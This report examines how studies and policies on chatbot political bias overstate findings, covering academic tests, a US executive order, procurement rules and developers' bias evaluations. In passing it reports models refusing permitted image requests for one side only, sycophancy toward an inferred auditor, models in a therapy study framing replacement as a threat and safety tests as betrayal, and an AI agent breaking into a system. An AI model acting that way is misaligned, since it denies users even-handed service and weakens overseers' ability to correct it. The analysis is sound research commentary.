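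The two measures disagree because a slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the spreads. GPT-4's answers varied almost twice as much from question to question as the public's averages did, which made its slope steeper. GPT-4 may have leaned left and also made unrelated errors. Or it may have answered as definitely as one person would, while averaging a divided population's answers gives a result near the middle of the scale.

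The team's other tests are better evidence of a political lean. The team had GPT-4 write short opinion essays on 19 themes from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective, 20 times each, and used another language model to compare the texts. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy, and equally close to both on two. On four of the 19 themes, the general essays' average similarity to the left-wing and right-wing essays differed by no more than 0.01.

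When the researchers asked ChatGPT for pictures, it refused to draw racial equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people from a right-wing perspective, but refused nothing from a left-wing one. It drew all three when they asked for a "moderate" right-wing perspective. They then got it to draw the themes it had refused by putting the request in a story about a researcher, and saw nothing obviously offensive in the results. Users could encounter these unequal refusals themselves, so this finding doesn't depend on what a questionnaire measures.

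In its second press release, the University of East Anglia said that ChatGPT "often declines to engage with mainstream conservative viewpoints". In the paper, ChatGPT refused only requests for pictures, and only on three of 19 themes.

| Step | What readers learn | Level of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the 2023 paper | With one prompt, text-davinci-003 usually gave the answers it attributed to Democrats | 2. It usually writes this |
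| The 2023 paper | ChatGPT has a systematic bias in three countries | 3. It tends to act this way across situations |
| The 2023 press release | ChatGPT's bias is "systemic" | 3, with a suggestion that the bias is part of the system |
| Chadwick | Science has confirmed users' suspicions | 3, now as a settled fact |
| The 2025 paper | ChatGPT's values are misaligned with the average American's | 4 and 5. It holds values, and they are not aligned |

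The biggest overstatement in the 2023 case occurred in the paper itself. The press release and headlines mostly removed qualifications from a claim that was already too strong.

### Readers who see a left lean

The flaws in these papers don't show that ChatGPT is neutral. Gizmodo covered the 2023 paper alongside another study, of 14 models, that placed ChatGPT and GPT-4 furthest towards left-wing libertarianism and Meta's LLaMA furthest towards right-wing authoritarianism. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that the 14-model study had excluded ChatGPT's refusals. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado also criticizes studies that force a model to choose from fixed answers, and he combines several methods instead.

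In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had people read models' answers instead of using questionnaires. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Participants compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). The researchers collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans.

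Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which people saw as the most neutral. The second-strongest perceived slant was in the models of Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers.

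One answer that people rated as left-leaning, from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, was that the United States should abolish the death penalty because human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers were more likely to present both sides, and people trusted them more.

These results support the claim that, in early 2025, most of these models' answers to these questions struck Americans as left-leaning. Democrats mostly agreed, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion. But the study measures perceptions, and Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral without being correct, and vice versa. A different set of 30 questions might also have produced a different slant.

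A real political lean may also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, accept that questionnaires usually place leading models on the political left, but argue that the answers partly reflect a model adapting to the kind of person it infers is asking. If so, a model's answers to a researcher's questionnaire may be a poor guide to what it tells a conservative farmer who asks about taxes.

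### Chatbots as patients

Claims grow in a similar way when researchers give chatbots tests designed for patients. Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave several leading chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test physicians use to look for early signs of dementia. Physicians generally consider a score of 26 or more out of 30 normal. The paper, *Age against the machine*, appeared in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, which is known for light-hearted papers.

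ChatGPT 4o scored 26, which counted as normal. ChatGPT 4 and Claude scored 25, one point below normal, and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The paper concluded that almost all the models except ChatGPT 4o showed signs of mild cognitive impairment. The science news service Scimex reported this under the headline *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of early dementia*.

The abstract, which Language Log's *Age against the machine* quotes, also calls age "a key determinant of cognitive decline" because older chatbots tended to score lower. But a decline is a change over time, and the study compared different models at one time. Gemini 1.0 was an earlier product that had probably never had the missing abilities, rather than one that had lost them. The comparison with dementia therefore fails on the point that matters most to a neurologist, which is that a person with dementia has lost earlier abilities.

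The journal's publisher, BMJ Group (2024), reports that the researchers acknowledge essential differences between brains and language models, and quotes their joke that neurologists may soon treat "new, virtual patients". All the models failed at tasks that required visual abstraction and planning, which a hospital would want to know before using one. The word "dementia" adds nothing to that warning and could lead a patient to think that chatbots get worse with age.

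In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were therapy clients and the researcher was their therapist. The researchers asked about the models' early years, relationships and fears, and promised to keep them "safe, supported and heard". The models described their training as a chaotic childhood, safety tests as betrayal and replacement by a newer model as a constant threat. Claude refused to play the client and said it had no feelings.

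The researchers then gave the models questionnaires for conditions including anxiety, depression and autism. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, one ChatGPT setting scored 12, moderate for a person, when it received the questions one at a time, and 0 when it received them all at once. ChatGPT often recognised a complete questionnaire and gave healthy answers. Gemini's most capable version scored 15 and 19 with the two methods, both in the severe range.

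A July 2026 revision of the paper covers 525 sessions and shows that anxiety scores depended on the therapist's manner. Scores were moderate or severe in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% of sessions with one who used cognitive therapy, but in none of the sessions with a therapist who was neutral or set firm boundaries.

The stories were more stable than the scores. They changed little when the researchers removed the earlier conversation, and similar themes came up in a performance review that had nothing to do with therapy. This is much better evidence of a tendency than a single transcript. Khadangi and colleagues say they make no claim about consciousness or suffering and that the scores aren't diagnoses. Yet the paper's subtitle says the method will "Reveal Internal Conflict in Frontier Models", and people who share the title online may not pass on the disclaimer.

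The practical concern raised in the paper doesn't depend on what the models feel. A lonely person who seeks support from a chatbot may start to feel responsible for it if the chatbot says it is ashamed and afraid of being replaced.

### What models "really think" of humans

In October 2026 the AI comparison platform ModelCompare asked 14 models from ten companies, three times each, for their most controversial opinion about humans. It told them to give their "own honest view" and not to hedge. One of the 42 replies was a refusal, from Grok 4.7. ModelCompare judged that 35 of the other 41 shared the theme that people put belonging before truth. The theme appeared in all three replies from nine of the models.

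The test repeated each question and named its models, which is more than many published papers do. But the staff who ran it sorted the replies by hand into a very broad category. Grok's statement that humans "would rather be wrong together than right alone" clearly fits. The staff also counted GPT-6.1 Terra's "Most humans care more about feeling like good people than about doing good", although it mentions neither belonging nor truth.

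The prompt called for something controversial and forbade qualifications, so models that made harsh remarks about humanity were following instructions. ModelCompare suggested that the models agreed because they had learned from much the same writing. If so, their replies reflect what people say about each other, including the old complaint that people follow the crowd.

Tech Times UK's *What Do AI Models Really Think of Humans?* (2026) gives the full prompt, describes the manual sorting and warns that the results don't prove anything about people. It also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 once replied that humans are far more decent than they believe. But the headline presents what the models wrote as what they "really think", a fourth-level claim that the article doesn't defend. Someone who saw only the headline could conclude that AI systems secretly despise people, which is much more alarming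 than anything ModelCompare tested.

### What people say they believe

These cases show what readers were told. To find out what they came to believe, somebody has to ask them.

*AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) surveyed 100 students about bias and trust. Of these, 86% recognised that AI can learn unintentional bias, while 19% trusted it to make ethical decisions. Only 16.3% were comfortable with AI in hiring, and 10.2% found AI video interviews acceptable. The study subtracts the average for the trust questions (19.5%) from the average for the awareness questions (76.7%) and reports the difference as an "awareness–trust gap" of 57.2 percentage points. This difference has no clear meaning, because the two averages come from different questions. A student can also know that AI is biased but distrust it in hiring for another reason, such as wanting to talk to a person.

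Trusting a chatbot to make an ethical decision is also different from believing that it shares one's values. A person might think a chatbot shares her values and still not want it to decide whether her father stays on a ventilator. Another might think it is indifferent to human welfare and trust it anyway, as people trust a calculator.

Wider surveys of the public have a similar limitation. Motoki and colleagues cite one in which the share of Americans apprehensive about AI's growing role in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Studies of ChatGPT multiplied over that period, but so did people's use of it and news about AI. The question doesn't mention AI's values, so the rise can't show what people thought about them.

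Warnings may have little effect on some users. In a study that Motoki and colleagues also cite, 69% of students in a Harvard computer science course were confident or very confident that AI-generated material was accurate, although their teachers had told them to think critically about it. The study had no comparison group of students who weren't warned, so we can't tell whether the warning lowered confidence.

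### An experiment with warnings about bias

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) offers better evidence, from a controlled experiment. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether people resist persuasion by a chatbot after reading that it is biased against their party. They recruited 2,144 Americans between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, in proportions meant to match the population by age, sex and party. All believed at least one of six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves.

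The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Each participant then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to talk them out of the belief.

| What participants saw first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken claim (scale from 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| A note that chatbots aren't perfectly neutral and that companies try to reduce bias | About the same |
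| A warning that the training data lean towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same warning, plus the political donations and statements of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and a photograph | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86. The share of people who fully reversed their opinion fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. In the transcripts, people who had read this warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

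Most of the effect came from the paragraph about training data, and the information about Altman's donations added little. Republicans read that ChatGPT had learned from "left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources, and progressive websites", while Democrats read that it had learned from right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites. A news story about the 2023 paper could easily contain a paragraph like the one Republicans read.

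After the conversation, participants rated how much they trusted AI chatbots for "reliable information on topics you care about", from complete distrust to complete trust. The strongest warning lowered these ratings by 0.10 standard deviations. If trust follows a bell curve, the average person who saw this warning would rank at about the 46th percentile of those who saw none. The warning lowered people's willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions by twice as much.

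The experiment shows that a short message about a chatbot's politics can change how people respond to it, but it didn't test the effect of reading a study. The warnings didn't describe any research, and each participant read only about a bias against their own party. A Democrat who learns that ChatGPT leans left might trust it more, or might not care. The researchers also measured trust after a long argument with the chatbot, which may have strengthened or weakened the warning's effect.

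### Separating studies from other causes

People have many other reasons to form opinions about a chatbot's values. Participants in the study by Westwood and colleagues saw a slant just from reading answers, so regular users could notice one on their own. Politicians were also alleging a slant before the 2023 paper came out. Gizmodo mentions earlier complaints from Senator Ted Cruz and others, and Donald Trump has since called AI "woke" and signed an order against "woke AI" in government. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that among people who had seen no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Any of these influences could explain that difference.

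Companies give the public a different impression from these studies. OpenAI said in February 2023 that the workers who fine-tuned ChatGPT trained it to refuse to give opinions on controversial political questions. ChatGPT's responses to Motoki's team also described it as neutral. Incidents may influence people's beliefs more than the studies or the companies' statements do, since a report that an AI agent broke into a real computer system describes something the agent did.

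None of these studies isolates the effect of reading published findings about a chatbot's values. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read different accounts of the same study and compare them with people who read about something else.

| Group | What it reads | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An article on how much electricity chatbots use | The starting point for comparison |
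| 2 | An exact account of what the researchers asked and what the model wrote | The effect of the finding itself |
| 3 | The university's press release | The effect of stronger wording |
| 4 | The press release and a rebuttal | Whether a correction works |
| 5 | A report of a real incident involving an AI agent | The effect of incidents |
| 6 | A company's statement that its chatbot is neutral | The effect of company statements |

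Half the people in each group would first spend 20 minutes asking the chatbot their own questions, which would show how much direct experience changes the results. Everyone would then rate how likely it is that the chatbot usually gives left-leaning answers, favours the left in other tasks, holds left-wing values, and behaves as they would want. A difference between groups 2 and 3 on the last two questions would mean the stronger wording had persuaded people of more than the data support.

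The researchers should also observe what people do. They could offer participants a chatbot's advice on a real decision and record who follows it, then repeat the questions a month later to see whether the effect lasts.

Such an experiment would need about 9,400 people in six groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, like the one on trust, each group would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.10², or 1,568 people. Asking about trust beforehand too would reduce the total, perhaps by half, because the researchers could then adjust for people's earlier opinions.

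Physicians and lawyers would need their own versions of the study, using findings from their fields. Physicians might read that a model gives less weight to patients' autonomy than other physicians do, and lawyers might read that GPT-5 applied the law correctly more often than federal judges. Recruiting thousands of either would be difficult, so a smaller study might look only for large effects, such as whether physicians who have read the finding stop showing a chatbot's advice to patients.

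## How governments and developers have responded to chatbot answers

Governments have acted on chatbots' answers before learning how the public interprets them. In July 2025, President Trump cited three examples of AI output to justify new federal purchasing rules. The same month, Missouri's attorney general demanded internal documents from four companies because of how chatbots had ranked recent presidents. OpenAI and Anthropic published political tests of their own models that autumn.

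### Three examples in an executive order

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July, covers the language models that federal agencies buy. Its opening section argues that ideologies built into AI models can distort their output, singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and gives three examples.

| Output described in the order | What the order infers from it | Level of claim |
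|---|---|---|
| A model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures | Its training put DEI ahead of accuracy | 2, it usually does this, plus a claim about the cause |
| A model refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races | DEI affects what models will produce | 2, it usually does this |
| A model wrote that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse | DEI affects what models say is right | 1, it wrote this once |

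The order cites no study. It also leaves out the models' names, the prompts, the dates and the number of attempts, so readers can't tell whether the third example was typical of that model or a single odd reply.

The second example has the best design, because it compares two requests that differ only in race. It resembles the unequal picture refusals in the February 2025 paper by Motoki and his co-authors, but the order doesn't connect the two. The first example needs evidence about the model's training, because the pictures alone can't show why the model drew them that way. But the pictures were inaccurate whatever the cause, and a buyer could reasonably object to that.

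Trump concludes from these cases that DEI "poses an existential threat to reliable AI". This combines a fourth-level claim (that models contain an ideology) with a fifth-level claim (that they fail to behave as the government wants). Three outputs can't support either claim about AI models in general. Two of the three are pictures, although the order defines the models it covers as ones that write text.

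### Truth-seeking and neutrality

Under the order, agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, giving priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means being a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

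The second principle also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A chatbot's answers can reveal a slant but not whether anyone intended it. A model that leans left only because of the web pages it was trained on could fail the first part of the principle while its developer complies with the second part. A company that deliberately gives its model a point of view may also be able to comply by disclosing it, for example by publishing the system prompt.

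The two principles can conflict when the evidence favours one party's position, because a truthful answer may then look partisan. The order doesn't rank one above the other.

### What agencies ask vendors for

On 11 December 2025, the director of the White House budget office, Russell Vought, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo telling agencies how to apply the order. He repeated the order's two principles but dropped the words "such as DEI". The memo's footnotes cite only government documents, so they provide no evidence that academic research shaped these rules either.

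Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often includes test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

If the planned use seems to require it, an agency can ask the vendor for more information, such as the system prompt, the content filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example of such a test, but he doesn't prescribe a test or a passing score.

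Agencies therefore judge compliance first from documents and later from complaints. Contracts should make the requirements a condition of payment, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should add the terms to existing contracts where feasible, before extending them at the latest. National security systems are exempt, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

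Writing on Lawfare, Merve Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The criticism about self-evaluation applies even more strongly to the minimum requirements, because an agency that asks for nothing else may never see a political test.

The Department of Energy applied the memo in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May. The letter's contract clause forbids an AI system to "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. The clause covers unintended slants too, but "systematically" implies that a single slanted answer wouldn't breach it.

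Contractors must test for bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and check compliance every year. They give the department a summary of the results if it asks. The clause describes the tests as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes them. If the department finds a material violation, the contractor gets a set period to correct it. After that, the department can withhold payment, switch off particular functions or end the contract.

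The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for many agencies, has proposed a stricter approach. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), lawyers at Jenner & Block, compare its two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model follows the principles, while the June draft requires them to "ensure" it. Both drafts would let the government test models at any time, without warning and with its own benchmarks. The government would have to reveal its methods only if it penalised a contractor for bias.

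Government testing would answer part of Hickok's criticism, and companies can't easily train a model to pass a test they haven't seen. But "ensure" is an impossible standard if it applies to every reply. If one in 1,000 of a model's political answers is slanted, an agency whose staff ask it 20,000 political questions a year will get about 20 slanted answers. BSA, a software industry group, called the way the clause implements the principles "infeasible" and pointed out that contractors can't impose requirements on the companies that develop the models.

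The June text is a draft. In its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA invited comments until 3 August and left open whether formal rulemaking would follow.

### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta in a case that began with a single question: "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had ranked Trump last. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bailey accused the companies of spreading "fake news".

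*Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, a statement from the Missouri Attorney General's Office, calls ranking the presidents a "straightforward historical question", but any ranking depends on how much weight to give a president's foreign policy, speeches and allies. Someone who gave most weight to the US embassy's move to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords, which Bailey cited, could rank Trump first. The prompt also required the chatbots to put somebody last.

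The statement doesn't specify how often anyone asked the question or which model versions answered. It lists Microsoft's Copilot among the chatbots that gave misleading answers but doesn't describe what Copilot wrote. Bailey cited these answers when he asked whether the companies had trained their chatbots to distort history, and he demanded internal records on how the companies select and censor what goes into the chatbots. He posed the distortion as a question, but he also referred to "AI-generated propaganda", which assumes the answer is yes.

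Bailey relied on a state law against deceptive business practices. He argued that the companies advertise their chatbots as neutral, so a biased answer could mislead consumers. To support this, he would need to identify what each company had promised and show that its chatbot regularly failed to deliver it.

The libertarian magazine Reason described Bailey's letters as harassment of companies for failing to spread pro-Trump propaganda. The technology newsletter Platformer, in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, read them as a complaint that companies weren't censoring their AI products enough. It saw a contradiction with Congressman Jim Jordan's inquiry into whether the Biden administration had pressed companies to censor AI products.

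### OpenAI's test of its own models

Tech Policy Press reports that the right has accused AI companies of bias against conservatives. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions the executive order when describing its test, and Anthropic had been reporting on political bias since February 2025, five months before Trump signed the order. Political pressure may have encouraged the companies to publish, but their accounts don't show that it did.

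OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (9 October 2025) criticises tests such as the Political Compass for relying on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI instead wrote roughly 500 questions on 100 topics and had the models answer in their own words. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question is a complaint about an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

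GPT-5 thinking, one of the tested models, graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. These numbers are hard to interpret because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero.

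The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions had more effect than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses, including those about recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If one response in 100 were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean a rate of 1% among political responses. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions. The Decoder noted that the framework uses OpenAI's own definitions and was mainly for English and American contexts.

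### Anthropic's paired prompts

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025), published on 13 November, describes Anthropic's test of whether a model helps both political sides equally. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair take opposing political positions, for example by asking for a persuasive essay for each side. A model gets a low score for even-handedness if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test separately measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

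| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed. The prompt instructed it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and, as Fortune (2025) reported, to be able to "pass the Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would accept. Anthropic says that system prompts can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 had no system prompt, which may partly explain its lower score, although Gemini also had none and came first.

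Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same responses, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% among human raters in a similar exercise. This makes it less likely that Claude favoured its own answers, but it doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans would accept the models' judgement.

Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test. Eleven days after publication, it corrected the reported share of Sonnet 4.5's responses that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%, which moved the model from below Grok 4 and Llama 4 to just above them.

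### How these tests compare with academic ones

The developers' tests avoid several weaknesses of the early academic work, but they also measure something different.

| Test | What the model does | Who or what judges the answers | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motoki and colleagues, 2023 | Rates 62 propositions, also while imitating party supporters | A statistical comparison | Its own answers are no closer to one party's than to the other's |
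| Westwood and colleagues, 2025 | Answers 30 political questions | 10,007 Americans | Readers see no slant |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Answers about 500 questions with different slants | GPT-5 thinking | The answers show few of five faults |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Carries out 1,350 pairs of opposing requests | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Both sides get equal help |

Neither company's main score shows which side a model favours. A model that consistently helped conservatives more could get the same even-handedness score as one that consistently helped liberals more, so the scores can't settle the charge that chatbots lean left. The study by Westwood and colleagues did measure the direction of slant, and Harrison reports that people in both parties saw a lean to the left.

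Its ranking of companies partly matches Anthropic's. Both place Google's models among the most neutral and rate OpenAI's as less neutral. They differ on xAI, whose models people rated as the second most slanted, while Grok 4 came second for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. The two studies used different model versions, which may explain the difference. A model could also help both sides equally when asked and still give answers to neutral questions that readers see as slanted.

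Developers are well placed to run large tests, but they choose the definition of bias, the questions and the grader, and they have a commercial interest in the result. Having Americans from both parties grade a random sample of the answers would improve these tests at little expense.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic has continued to report results on the test for new models. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), from April, gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also wrote that three outside organisations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, were helping to review how Claude handles free expression.

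In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came mainly from requests for humorous political stories and for persuasive arguments. Anthropic now gives results both with and without its system prompt, which makes it easier to separate the model's own behavior from the effect of its instructions. A Claude model still does the grading, however, and scores this close to 100% leave little room to distinguish between new models.

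OpenAI updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (OpenAI, 2026) on 20 October, shortly before the US midterm elections. The document restates OpenAI's aim of political neutrality and refers to the 2025 evaluation, but gives no new scores.

### Whether answers are a fair basis for rules

Governments have a good reason to judge a chatbot by its answers. An agency that puts a chatbot on its benefits website is buying those answers and can reject lopsided ones, regardless of the model's values. The executive order similarly says that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI products but may be selective about what it buys. A consumer regulator can likewise compare a product with its advertising.

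But the evidence has to fit the promise. A promise of neutrality is about a pattern, so Missouri's single question can't disprove it.

Critics of this use of evidence worry that rules based on a few embarrassing answers will reward surface neutrality. Companies could satisfy Bailey by having their chatbots decline to compare presidents, but that wouldn't show how the models treat politicians in other tasks. Surface neutrality can also mislead graders. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that in Anthropic's own check, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

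An agency could also buy a model that passes every question-and-answer test and then use it for a different task, such as summarising 10,000 public comments on a proposed rule. The model might give supporters' arguments in full and reduce opponents' to a sentence, without stating an opinion. To detect this, the agency could give the model sets of comments that are identical except for which side they take, and compare the summaries.

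The critics' objection is stronger against relying on isolated answers than against judging products by their output. A well-designed test can penalise evasion, as Anthropic's does by counting refusals, and can include the work an agency needs done. GSA's plan for unannounced tests would make it harder for vendors to prepare only for known questions. But a vendor that learns the method only when it faces a penalty can't point out flaws beforehand, such as options that always appear in the same order. GSA could publish the method in advance and keep only the questions secret.
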